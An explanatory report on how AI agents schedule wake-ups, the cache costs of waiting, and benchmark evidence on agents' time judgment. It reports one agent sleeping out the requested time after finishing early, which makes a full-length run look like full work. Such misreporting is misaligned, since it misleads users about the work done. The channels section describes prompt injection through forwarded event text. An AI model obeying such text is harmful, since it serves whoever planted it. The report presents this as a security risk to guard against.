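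Feng and colleagues also found an instruction in Letta Code that requires the agent to schedule a future wake-up whenever it makes a commitment that goes beyond its current turn. Chatbots commonly make promises like "I'll check again tomorrow", which a model can't keep without a timer. The instruction is only a prompt, and the code doesn't enforce it. Feng and colleagues read the software without running it, so it isn't clear how often agents follow the instruction.

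According to Letta's *Schedules*, each job in the list has its own name, description and prompt, and can run once or repeatedly. A job can also specify a conversation and, if the schedule is stored in Letta's cloud, a computer. An agent can therefore schedule an hourly health check on one machine and a 10 a.m. summary of the previous day's code changes. It can look up past runs and delete jobs it no longer needs.

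By default, every scheduled run starts a new conversation, which keeps repeated checks from filling up the main one. The agent can instead tie a job to its current conversation. In a new conversation, a prompt such as "check whether it's finished" is useless unless the agent's memory records what "it" was. Amp avoids this problem by always waking the agent with its full history.

Agents in Letta Code manage their scheduled jobs by running commands. Letta's *Scheduling Tasks*, a set of instructions the agent can load when needed, tells it to use the "letta cron" command for everything from a reminder in 30 minutes to a question every morning. The user can run the same commands to see or delete the agent's scheduled jobs. Version 0.31.0 added commands to pause and resume a job.

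More scheduling options also give the agent more ways to make mistakes. Letta reads recurring schedules in UTC, not in the user's time zone. If an agent in Berlin writes a schedule for nine o'clock without converting it, the briefing arrives at ten in winter and eleven in summer. A delay of 600 seconds doesn't depend on the time zone. If Letta Code is closed when a one-time job stored on the user's computer is due, and stays closed for more than five minutes, it may mark the job as missed and never run it.

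#### Jobs that outlive their purpose

A recurring job is less likely than a chain of single delays to end too early, because the agent doesn't have to renew it. But it continues until somebody removes it, so checks that nobody needs any more are more likely to build up in the job list. The agent therefore needs to review the list, and ideally to give each temporary job an end date when creating it.

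A small mistake in a recurring job can also be expensive, because the harness repeats the job automatically. Docker, whose agents can create, list and cancel their own schedules, rejects any recurring interval shorter than a minute. It gives the example of an agent that writes "every:1s" when it means "every:1h", which would schedule 3,600 wake-ups an hour instead of one.

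## What a wake-up costs and how long to wait

The number of wake-ups is a poor guide to the cost of a schedule. Eleven checks on the same job can cost less than two checks, because the cost of each check depends heavily on how recently the model last read the session.

### The price of one model call

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Park and colleagues divide the cost of one model call into four parts:

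cost = (read price × R) + (write price × W) + (input price × U) + (output price × O)

R is the number of tokens the provider reads from the prompt cache, and W is the number of new tokens it writes to the cache. U is the number of new tokens it processes without caching, and O is the number of tokens the model outputs. The harness can choose whether to cache new text. Caching costs more than plain input but makes the text much cheaper to reread on the next call.

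Park and colleagues paid $0.22 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 cache reads, $5.50 for cache writes, $4.40 for uncached input and $22 for output. These prices include a 10% surcharge, which Anthropic also charges its direct customers, for keeping processing in the United States.

Sessions average about 100,000 tokens in one of the two collections of real coding sessions that Park and colleagues studied. Rereading a session of that length from a live cache costs 2.2 cents. Once the cache has expired, the provider has to process and store the whole session again, which costs 55 cents, or 25 times as much. The harness could save 11 cents by not storing the text, but the next call in the same run would then cost 44 cents instead of 2.2.

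Most runs need a second call because the model has to read the result of any tool it uses. Park and colleagues found that rereading old context becomes the largest cost as sessions grow, rising from 13–30% of the total in the shortest sessions to 53–73% in the longest. Among sessions of similar length, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much. This evidence comes from benchmark tasks and people using coding agents, so it is weak evidence about agents that mostly wait, which also have to pay to reprocess context when their caches expire.

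### Checking on a 47-minute build

Suppose an agent with a 100,000-token session starts a 47-minute build on another company's servers, where the harness can't track it. For simplicity, assume that each check is a single model call that takes no time, the session doesn't grow, and the cache expires after five minutes without a call.

The agent could check every 4½ minutes, the delay Anthropic recommends so that each check comes before the cache expires. It could follow the backoff rule from Hermes, with gaps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 15 and 15 minutes. Or it could guess that the build will take 45 minutes, check then, find it unfinished, and check again 4½ minutes later.

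| Schedule | Wake-ups | Empty wake-ups | Detection delay | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4½ minutes | 11 | 10 | 2½ minutes | $0.24 |
| Backoff | 7 | 6 | 13 minutes | $2.27 |
| 45 minutes, then 4½ | 2 | 1 | 2½ minutes | $0.57 |

The agent discovers the finished build at 49½ minutes whether it uses the frequent checks or the guess. But the cache is always live for the frequent checks, which cost 2.2 cents each, while the guess costs 55 cents for the first wake-up alone.

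Backoff costs the most because four of its seven gaps are longer than five minutes, and each of those four wake-ups costs the full 55 cents. It also checks at minute 45 and not again until minute 60. This is partly bad luck, since the same rule would have caught a 44-minute build one minute after it finished. Nous Research recommends backoff for idle waits because every wake-up is a full agent turn. That would be good advice if all wake-ups cost the same, but here backoff costs nine times as much as the frequent schedule despite making four fewer checks.

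One reading after the cache expires costs as much as 25 readings from a live cache. On input cost alone, checking every 4½ minutes is therefore cheaper than waking once at the end if the wait is shorter than about 1 hour 52 minutes, the time covered by 25 checks. This limit varies a lot between models. The table below uses the current prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, without the surcharge.

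| Model | 100,000 tokens, live cache | 100,000 tokens, after expiry | Wait below which frequent checks are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $0.02 | $1.00 | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.50 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.25 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Opus 5 | $0.05 | $0.63 | 56 minutes |

Frequent checks are more economical on the newer models because Anthropic has cut the price of cache reads faster than its other prices. A cache read costs 10% of the input price on Opus 5, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2.

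The five minutes are easy to overrun because Anthropic counts them from the start of the last request, not from the end of the reply. If the model takes four minutes to write a reply, the next request has to start within about a minute of the reply's end. With a delay of 4½ minutes, the next request can miss the cache if the last reply took more than 30 seconds. One miss would raise the cost of the frequent checks from 24 cents to 77, more than the guess costs.

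### When frequent checks cost more

The figures so far include only the first reading of the session at each wake-up. Each run also produces output and may call the model several times. If these extras cost x dollars per run, the frequent checks cost 0.242 + 11x dollars and the guess costs 0.572 + 2x dollars. The costs are equal when x is about 3.7 cents, which pays for one more reading of the session and roughly 670 tokens of output.

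A self-paced loop can easily exceed that. The agent might use one call to check the build, another to set its next wake-up, and a third to finish its reply. The two additional readings cost 4.4 cents, which brings the totals before any output to 73 cents for the frequent checks and 66 for the guess. In practice the two schedules probably cost about the same, and the frequent checks cost more if the model thinks at length on each run. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, thinking counts as output, which costs about five times as much as input. Backoff would still cost more than the frequent checks unless the extras came to about 51 cents per run.

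Each check also adds to the session. If it adds 1,000 tokens, the frequent schedule costs about seven cents more over the 47 minutes. But if the agent continues for a day, it makes 320 checks and the session grows from 100,000 tokens to 420,000. Rereading the original session then costs $7.04, while storing and rereading the additions costs about $13. The agent rereads all the earlier checks at each new one, so the cost of rereading the additions grows with the square of the number of checks.

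Some per-token prices also rise with the length of the prompt. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Input above 272,000 tokens costs double on the GPT models that Park and colleagues used. A cheap loop can therefore become expensive as its prompt grows.

A fresh session avoids most of these costs. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to run a loop in a new session, since each wake-up otherwise carries the whole earlier conversation. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the documentation for its recurring check, estimates that a fresh session reduces a run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 5,000 tokens, a wake-up costs 2.75 cents even if nothing is in the cache. At that price, the frequent checks on the build cost 30 cents, backoff costs 19 cents and the guess costs 5.5 cents, so fewer wake-ups do lower the bill.

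This matters a lot for OpenClaw because it usually checks every 30 minutes, and a five-minute cache expires long before the next check. With Opus 5.5, input for 48 checks would cost $26.40 a day in a 100,000-token session, but at most $1.32 if each check started a fresh session of 5,000 tokens.

The saving is smaller in harnesses with long built-in instructions. Park and colleagues counted 12,800 tokens of prompts and tool descriptions in Claude Code before the user had typed anything. Processing those tokens without a cache would cost about seven cents.

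### Longer-lived caches

Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache. Reads cost the same, but writes cost twice the input price instead of 1.25 times, so storing the example session would cost 88 cents instead of 55. Each expiry adds about 53 cents, so the longer cache recovers the extra 33 cents the first time it prevents one.

How long Claude Code's cache lasts depends on how the user pays. Anthropic gives the main conversation a one-hour cache if the user has a subscription and is within its included usage. Users with an API key, and subscribers who have gone over to paid credits, get five minutes unless they change a setting. The guidance that steers Claude away from five-minute delays is useful for users with the five-minute cache, but the one-hour cache doesn't expire at that point. Subscribers within their included usage don't pay for each request, but every wake-up still counts towards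 their usage limits.

OpenAI's default cache on recent models lasts at least 30 minutes, and each read extends it. The table below compares the three schedules for the build under different caches, again counting one reading of the session per wake-up. It uses the rates Park and colleagues paid for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Schedule | Opus 5.5, five-minute cache | Opus 5.5, one-hour cache | GPT-6.1 Sol, 30-minute cache |
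|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4½ minutes | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Backoff | $2.27 | $0.15 | $0.08 |
| 45 minutes, then 4½ | $0.57 | $0.04 | $0.29 |

Each cache has a different cheapest schedule. A 30-minute cache never expires under backoff, whose longest gap is 15 minutes, but it does expire under the 45-minute guess. OpenAI may keep text longer than it promises, so the guess could cost less than 29 cents. The one-hour column leaves out the extra 33 cents for initially storing the session. Even so, the table shows that a good delay for one provider, or even one payment plan, isn't necessarily good for another.

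OpenAI also sells a 12-hour cache, with writes at 2.5 times the input price. Suppose an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol wakes once an hour, 11 times after the session is first stored. If it uses the 30-minute cache and stores the session again each time, the total can reach $3.30, compared with $0.67 for the 12-hour cache. Reads don't restart the 12-hour clock. An agent that switches an existing session to the longer cache pays the full 12-hour write price.

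A harness can also keep a cache alive without waking the agent. Anthropic lets programs send a request with an output limit of zero, which processes the prompt without generating a reply. Anthropic suggests this for preparing a prompt before the first user arrives, but it should also refresh a cache during a long wait. In the build example, nine of these requests would cost 20 cents and the two real checks another 4.4 cents. The total matches the input cost of the frequent checks but avoids nine unnecessary replies and doesn't make the session longer.

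### The best fixed interval

An agent waiting for a build has some idea of when the wait will end. A website can fail at any time, so an agent watching one needs an interval that balances the expense of checking against the harm of finding out late.

Let c be the cost of one wake-up, r the average number of events per minute, and k the loss for each minute that an event goes unnoticed. If the agent wakes every T minutes, wake-ups cost c/T per minute. An event goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so with r events per minute the delays cost rkT/2 per minute. The total is:

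c/T + rkT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + rk/2 = 0. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c / (rk))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the owner spends as much on checks as the delays cost.

Engineers use the same formula for equipment whose failures show up only on inspection, such as emergency generators and stored missiles. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), derives it and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often to reorder stock. In the stock formula, the cost of placing an order replaces c, and the cost of storing goods replaces k.

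Suppose the website fails once a week on average, and each minute of unnoticed failure costs the owner $1. A week has 10,080 minutes, so r is 1/10,080. If each wake-up starts a fresh session and costs 2.75 cents, the best interval is √(2 × 0.0275 × 10,080), or about 23½ minutes. Checks and delays together cost $3.36 a day.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. At 30 minutes the total would be $3.46, only ten cents more. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by 25%. Because of the square root, the owner's estimate of r or k can be wrong by a factor of four before the total rises by 25%. This tolerance is useful because few people know how often their website will fail or what a minute of failure costs them.

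### How an expired cache breaks the formula

If the agent watches the website from its 100,000-token session, the cost of a wake-up, c, is 2.2 cents for intervals that keep the five-minute cache alive and 55 cents for longer ones. This violates the formula's assumption that every wake-up costs the same.

With c at 2.2 cents, the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes. But the cache expires during that wait, so each check costs 55 cents and the total comes to about $39 a day. With c at 55 cents, the formula gives 105 minutes and a total of $15 a day. Checking every 4½ minutes is cheaper than either, at $7.36 a day, of which $7.04 is for the checks. The worst choices are intervals just past the expiry, since waking every five minutes and always missing the cache would cost about $159 a day.

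The best interval is therefore either the longest one that keeps the cache alive or the one the formula gives at the full price, and the owner has to compare the two. Any interval between them either costs more than the first or is further from the best point than the second. The comparison should also include the cost of output and session growth. Over a day of frequent checks, growth alone would add about $13, which makes the 105-minute interval cheaper again, though fresh sessions still cost much less than either.

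### When a variable interval is better

Suppose the website is equally likely to fail in any minute, whether it has been running for an hour or a month. Statisticians call such events memoryless. When a check finds nothing wrong, the cost of a wake-up and the chance of a failure in the next minute are the same as they were after the previous check. The best wait is therefore the same too, so the interval should stay constant.

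Varying the interval without a reason increases the average delay before the agent notices a failure. An agent that alternates between waits of 10 and 50 minutes makes as many checks as one that wakes every 30 minutes. But a failure is five times as likely to happen during a long wait as during a short one, so the average delay is almost 22 minutes instead of 15. Self-pacing can beat a well-chosen fixed interval only if the agent knows something about when the next change is due.

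If the chance of an event changes over time, the agent should use the same formula with the current rate in place of the average. *Inspection Policies* derives this rule as an approximation. The frequency of checks should be proportional to the square root of the event rate, so the agent should halve its interval when an event becomes four times as likely.

The benefit of varying the interval can be small. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compare schedules for a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The machine lasts 200 units of time on average, an inspection costs 20, and each unit of unnoticed failure costs 1. In the best schedule, inspections come at times 123, 200, 270 and 337, so the gaps shrink, and the expected cost is 95.1. The square-root rule comes close at 95.5. The best constant interval, about 88 units, would cost 99.7 by the same formula, less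 than 5% above the optimum. An agent with only a vague sense that something is becoming more likely won't gain much by choosing its own delays.

Kaio and Osaki also study inspections that sometimes miss a failure. A clean result then leaves some chance that the machine has already failed, so the next check should come a little sooner, even if the failure rate is constant. In one example with a 10% chance of missing a failure, the first wait is 15.1 time units and all later ones are 13.4. An agent that reads logs will also miss some problems, which could justify slightly shorter waits after the first check.

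By the same reasoning, backing off by doubling the interval makes sense if the event rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was. That might be true of comments on a pull request, which often arrive soon after it opens and then stop. But a build becomes more likely to finish as time passes, so backoff lengthens the gaps between checks when they should get shorter.

An agent may also not know the event rate at the start. A long quiet period then suggests that events are rare, so the agent has good reason to check less often. However, the interval should grow more slowly than the quiet period. If the agent's estimate of the rate is inversely proportional to the length of the quiet period, it should double its interval only once that period has quadrupled.

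Self-pacing helps much more with the 47-minute build, because the agent can estimate precisely how long it will take. If earlier builds took between 44 and 50 minutes, this one will almost certainly not finish successfully in the first 40. The agent can therefore skip nine of the eleven frequent checks and still notice the end just as soon. In fresh sessions, that reduces the input cost from 30 cents to 5.5 cents.

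But the agent can't use earlier durations to predict a crash. If this build crashes after six minutes, the frequent checks reveal it three minutes later, while the agent that guessed 45 minutes finds out 39 minutes later. If one build in ten crashes like this, the guess saves about 23 cents per build on average but adds 3.6 minutes of delay, so it is worthwhile only if a minute of delay costs less than about 6 cents. A minute of a developer's time spent waiting for the result costs far more than that. The agent could avoid most of this delay by adding one check at minute nine, for another 2.75 cents.

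## Whether agents can judge time

Self-pacing depends on how well the agent judges time. Before it goes idle, it has to estimate how long the thing it is waiting for will take. The agent's 45-minute guess for the build saved money because the build took 47 minutes. If the agent had guessed 90, it would have seen the result 43 minutes late. When the agent wakes, it has to work out how much time has passed and which of its information is now out of date.

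### Why a model has no internal clock

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) contrasts clock time with a model's "token time", which advances only when the model reads or writes text. Token time stops between turns, so the model cannot distinguish a wait of ten seconds from one of ten days. The length of the next message is a poor guide to how long the wait was, since a user may have spent an hour typing one line or a second pasting ten pages.

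A model could in theory estimate elapsed time while it is writing by counting its own tokens, but it would have to know how fast it writes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds over a network connection and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. Some providers also sell the same model at several speeds, and the prompt doesn't include the hardware, the connection or the speed chosen.

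The model therefore has to get the time from a timestamp the harness adds, a clock tool, or clues in its transcript. Most coding agents have all three, so the practical question is how well they use them.

### Working for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested time, forecast how long a task will take them, and estimate afterwards how long it took. It used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering science questions, programming, office work and AI research. The main agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

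For the first skill, each task included an instruction to work on it for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task in three separate runs with different requested times, usually spaced by a factor of four. The agents could check a clock and decide when to stop, but a hidden limit ended any run at twice the task's longest requested time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
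|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical deviation from the request | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical forecast error | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

The deviation is a factor in either direction, so an agent with a deviation of 2 might work for 5 or 20 minutes when asked for 10. Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest ones, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It did better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

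Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable's deviation was 3.14 in Claude Code and 2.99 in Codex, while Astra's was 1.34 in Claude Code and 1.10 in Codex. Astra lost some accuracy outside Codex, its usual harness, perhaps partly because the swapped runs went through a different provider, but most of the gap between Fable and Astra comes from the models.

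Some of Fable's overruns happen because it tends to think first and starts counting only when it first checks the clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, then checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A timestamp in the prompt wouldn't have prevented this, because the model receives no new information during a long stretch of thinking.

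There is little evidence about agents that run for days. Only four of the 222 tasks had requested times longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent ran each task only once per requested time.

### Time spent and work done

Astra keeps time best, but it doesn't always use all the time it has for work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify what Astra was doing near the end of 158 runs. In 14, it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

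The 49 runs on multi-step tasks that ended on time include all 14 sleeping runs (29%). Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end of only 11 of the 49. A user who sees that an agent ran for the full hour therefore can't conclude that it worked for an hour.

Sleeping often did not harm the result. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for only about a quarter. Sleeping may even be better than an hour of pointless re-checking. But if the user asked for an hour's work and the agent finishes after ten minutes, it should say so, so that the user can give it something else to do or point out what is missing. Extra time sometimes helps a lot. On one office task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

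### Forecasting and looking back

Forecasting is closer to what a self-pacing agent has to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a task would take it, then timed a separate run with no requested duration. Most forecasts were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

Astra follows a requested time closely, which it can do by watching a clock, but its forecasts of how long a task would take were off by a typical factor of 2.9. The forecasts of all three agents rose roughly in proportion to the real times. Sol's were about three times too high on average for both short and long tasks, so a harness could remove much of the error by dividing them by three.

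Slightly older models did worse. In a preliminary study of programming tasks, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for almost every task, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes.

Agents can estimate how long they have worked much more easily when the transcript contains clues such as file dates, build logs and lines like "Finished in 2.34s". On 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Much of the error came from short science questions, and without them the factor was between 1.4 and 2.0 for all three.

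This matters for agents that run for weeks, because their harnesses often replace an old transcript with a summary or start a fresh session, and either can remove the same clues. Notes for a later run should include times, for example "started the migration at 14:05" rather than "started the migration".

Garikaparthi's results, published in April 2026, were worse, but they come from older models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. On 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. The two small open models' estimates had no clear relationship to the real times. GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by difficulty. Given 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder one was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice.

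Garikaparthi also tested models on six multi-step tasks with tools, such as debugging a project, and their estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes. Newer agents are more accurate, with forecasts that are off by a factor of about 3 and still tend to be too long, and estimates after the task that are nearly correct. Part of the improvement in these later estimates comes from the harness, since Garikaparthi's models had no timestamps to look back at in the single-turn tests.

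### Knowing when information is out of date

An agent that wakes after three days has to decide which of its old findings it can still trust. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. In their test conversations, an agent looks something up with a tool, time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can reply from the old result or call the tool again. Calling it again makes sense for an auction price from three hours ago, but not for the radius of the Earth.

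At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it checks again when people would, and how often it answers directly when people would. A model that always checks therefore gets 50%, the same as guessing.

The tests covered 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%, and most checked more often in both kinds of case. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four points for a few models and nothing for most.

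The models also checked more often in longer conversations, even after the researchers accounted for elapsed time. They may have treated the number of messages as a sign of the conversation's age. This would be a bad rule for an agent that mostly sleeps, because its transcript can be short even when it is a week old.

Cheng and colleagues found that detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini a lot but did little for most other models. Training on such decisions greatly improved all five small open models they trained. This suggests the weakness is fixable and the 65% ceiling applies only to old models.

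A newer test shows that the problem persists in at least some models. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models, two Qwen models and a model called hy3, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In one example, a user books a health check for May 6, returns to the conversation on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The agents reliably looked up the date, but many still told the user to prepare for the appointment, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that it had passed.

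The error disappeared when the harness supplied today's date, the appointment's date and the fact that the appointment had passed. Agents that treated the appointment as past often assumed, with no evidence in the record, that the user had attended.

An agent that wakes the morning after a planned overnight software release might still prepare for the release, or it might assume that the release succeeded. A timestamp in the wake-up prompt may not prevent these mistakes. A line such as "release due at 02:00, now 09:00, no result recorded" would save the agent from working out how the release time relates to the current time.

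### Estimating how long something else will take

None of these results directly measures how well an agent can choose a delay. An agent's own running time depends on how fast the model writes and when it stops. A build's duration depends on the code and the machine, and the wait for an email reply depends on a person. A model could easily predict build times well even if it predicts its own running time badly, since people write much more about how long builds take than about how long models run.

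She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, did measure the choice of a delay. Their agents started a simulated job on a computer cluster, chose how long to sleep, and then checked whether it was done. The three kinds of job averaged 35, 45 and 55 seconds. The score, where lower is better, was:

score = number of checks × e^(delay in noticing / length of the job)

This penalizes oversleeping lightly. An agent that checks once can oversleep by up to 69% of the job's length and still beat one that checks twice, the second time exactly when the job ends.

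Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over 12 rounds as they saw their earlier results. However, the prompt told the agents to start with a cautious guess and then cut it by 10–20% at a time, which weakens the evidence that they learned to judge time. GPT-5.1 did well from the start. Qwen3-next always slept for 60 seconds, which happened to suit these jobs but would be useless for a two-hour job.

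A longer trial with Kimi K2 shows how such learning can go wrong. The model first waited 60, 90 and 120 seconds for jobs that averaged 55, 45 and 35, so it gave the quickest job the longest wait. Later it attributed a drop in its waits for one job, from 90 seconds to 45, to a faster system, when it had shortened the waits itself. The history it received listed how long it had slept and how often it had checked, but not when the job had finished. A harness should record finishing times if the agent is meant to learn from experience.

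Jobs that take longer than a minute are more relevant to scheduling. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the running time of a machine-learning job from a description that includes its size and hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 came within a factor of two on 93% of 121 custom training runs, with an average error of 27%. It did so on 80% of 45 runs that used a standard training library, or 98% after seeing five examples. The open models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B came within a factor of two on only about 30% of the custom runs.

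This is probably the best evidence that a strong model can choose a sensible delay for outside work. The estimates are still rough, since a 27% error on a 47-minute build would be almost 13 minutes. Accuracy also varies by task. For one kind of language-model computation, only 22% of Opus 5.5's estimates without examples were within a factor of two. A simple linear formula fitted to 465 earlier runs did about as well as the model on the custom training jobs, at 92%, so the model's judgment may be unnecessary if a harness has a good record of similar jobs.

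Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*. They argue that no one can know before a command starts how long it will take, because this depends on what else the machine is doing and how quickly remote services respond. When they replayed coding agents' commands on an idle machine, the commands finished about ten times faster than in the original runs. The commands' ranking by duration also changed, so one of the slowest on one machine wasn't necessarily slow on another.

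The two findings are compatible. Molakalapalli and colleagues timed jobs on one university's cluster and excluded the time jobs spent in the queue, while Liu and colleagues studied builds and tests on machines with very different loads. An agent's forecast is likely to be good where conditions are stable and poor on a busy shared server.

Good timing also takes more than a good forecast. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks in a simulated home, such as running a device for a set period, checking the effect, and canceling a planned action that has become unsafe. Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 tasks, and Astra and Sol did so on 8 each. On *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of monitoring, most of GPT-5.4's failures with a sleep tool came from giving up before the event.

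Liu and colleagues propose reading a job's progress while it runs instead of guessing how long it will take. In one real build, the compiler printed the name of each of 66 files as it reached them, at a steady pace. If such a build has finished 40 files after 140 seconds, it needs about 90 more seconds. They designed this method for the servers that run the model, but a self-pacing agent could use the same information by checking once early and setting its next delay from the result.

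However, the agent has to leave that information visible. In Liu and colleagues' runs, agents cut or hid the output of their commands for five-sixths of tool time, usually to keep the transcript short. Writing the full output to a log file would keep the transcript just as short and let the agent check progress when it next wakes. Even then, a clear measure of the remaining work was available for only 38–51% of tool time in the collections they studied. For the rest, and for anything that depends on a person's reply, the agent still has to guess.

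## Waiting for an event instead of a time

An agent doesn't have to guess how long a build will take if a program can wake it when the build ends. In this kind of wait, called a condition wait, a small program checks for a relevant change, and the model runs only after one occurs. The program may still check every few seconds, but its checks use almost no compute because they don't involve a language model.

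### Claude Code's Monitor tool

Claude can wait for a long job by running a command that repeatedly sleeps and checks whether the job has finished, but this keeps its turn open until then. Anthropic (2026) therefore added the Monitor tool to Claude Code in April. Claude writes a short script, starts it in the background, and keeps working or ends its turn. Each line the script prints arrives in the session as a new message, and Claude reacts to it.

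Anthropic suggests using Monitor to follow a log file, check the status of a pull request or watch a folder for changes. Some servers send updates over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so messages can arrive at any time. Claude can connect to the WebSocket directly instead of writing a script, and each text message becomes one event.

For the 47-minute build on another company's servers, Claude could write a script that requests the build's status every 30 seconds and prints a line when the status changes. Claude would then learn of any result, including an early crash, at most about half a minute late. An agent that only guesses how long the build will take can't detect an early crash that quickly.

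Every watch has a deadline of five minutes by default and 30 at most. When the deadline passes, Claude gets one notice so it can restart the watch. Even with the longest deadline, Claude would wake twice during this build, once after 30 minutes and once at the end. In a 100,000-token session with Opus 5.5 and a five-minute cache, both wake-ups come after the cache has expired, so reading the session costs $1.10 in total. Checking every 4½ minutes costs 24 cents on the same assumptions. With a one-hour cache, the two wake-ups cost 4.4 cents. A condition wait notices a change fastest, but it is not always the cheapest choice for a long session.

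The number of wake-ups also depends on what the script prints. A script that passes on every line of a busy log wakes Claude constantly. If it prints only lines that contain "build succeeded", Claude doesn't learn about a crash until the deadline. The description of *monitor* (2026), an open-source package with a similar tool, warns that the filter must also cover failures because "silence ≠ success". For a single notification that a job is done, the description recommends a background command that exits when the job does, instead of a stream of messages.

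### Events from outside systems

Claude starts a Monitor watch itself, while the user sets up a channel. Channels, which Anthropic offers as a research preview, let outside systems push events into a Claude Code session that is already open. If a test fails, the alert arrives in a session where Claude has already been working on the code, so Claude doesn't have to reconstruct the problem from scratch.

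A channel is a small program that runs on the same machine as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes two main types. For chat apps such as Telegram, the program regularly checks the app's servers for new messages. For test services and error trackers, it waits for them to send a web request (a webhook) and forwards the contents to Claude.

If several events arrive while Claude is busy, Claude Code holds them and delivers them together on the next turn. This is useful when one bad change breaks ten tests, since Claude can deal with all ten reports at once.

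Events arrive only while the session is open, and Claude Code doesn't confirm that it has received them. If the session hasn't loaded the channel, or the organization's policy blocks it, Claude Code drops the events without returning an error. A developer who needs confirmation has to record each event and give Claude a tool for reporting back.

Channels also carry a security risk that ordinary timers don't, because an event can contain text from a stranger, including instructions meant to mislead the agent. A timer usually sends a prompt that the user or the agent wrote. The approved channels therefore accept messages only from senders on a list. Anthropic advises developers to check who sent a message, not which chat group it came from, because otherwise anyone in an approved group could send Claude instructions. Some risk remains even with these checks, since a trusted error tracker might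 forward an error message that includes text a visitor typed into a web form.

### An inbox between the events and the agent

The simplest design lets each source of events start the agent directly. Anthropic advises against this in its guide to always-on agents, because near-simultaneous events can set off runs that interfere with each other, and an event may disappear if something crashes. The guide recommends an event inbox instead. A basic one has three parts:

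- a durable list of events, usually a database table
- a handler, usually a web address to which the sources send their events, which writes each event to the list
- a worker, usually a background service, which reads events from the list and passes them to the agent

Suppose a test fails on a pull request just as a reviewer comments on it. If both events start the agent directly, two runs may edit the same file and overwrite each other's work. With an inbox, the handler stores both events, and the worker can pass them to the agent one at a time. If the agent crashes before it gets to the comment, the comment is still in the inbox.

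The inbox should also track the status of each event, and it can filter out duplicates. If the worker marks an event as done before the run, a crash during the run loses the event. If it marks the event afterwards, a crash during the run makes the agent handle the event again, and it might, for example, post the same reply twice. Losing an event is usually worse than repeating one, but the agent should check for traces of an earlier attempt before it acts.

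Claude Code's channels have the handler but not the durable list, so if a test fails while the session is closed, Claude won't receive the event later unless the channel's developer has added storage.

Scheduled tasks can send their prompts to the same inbox as other events. The worker then keeps a nightly check from colliding with a run that an event started, so the developer doesn't need a separate rule.

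### SentinelBench

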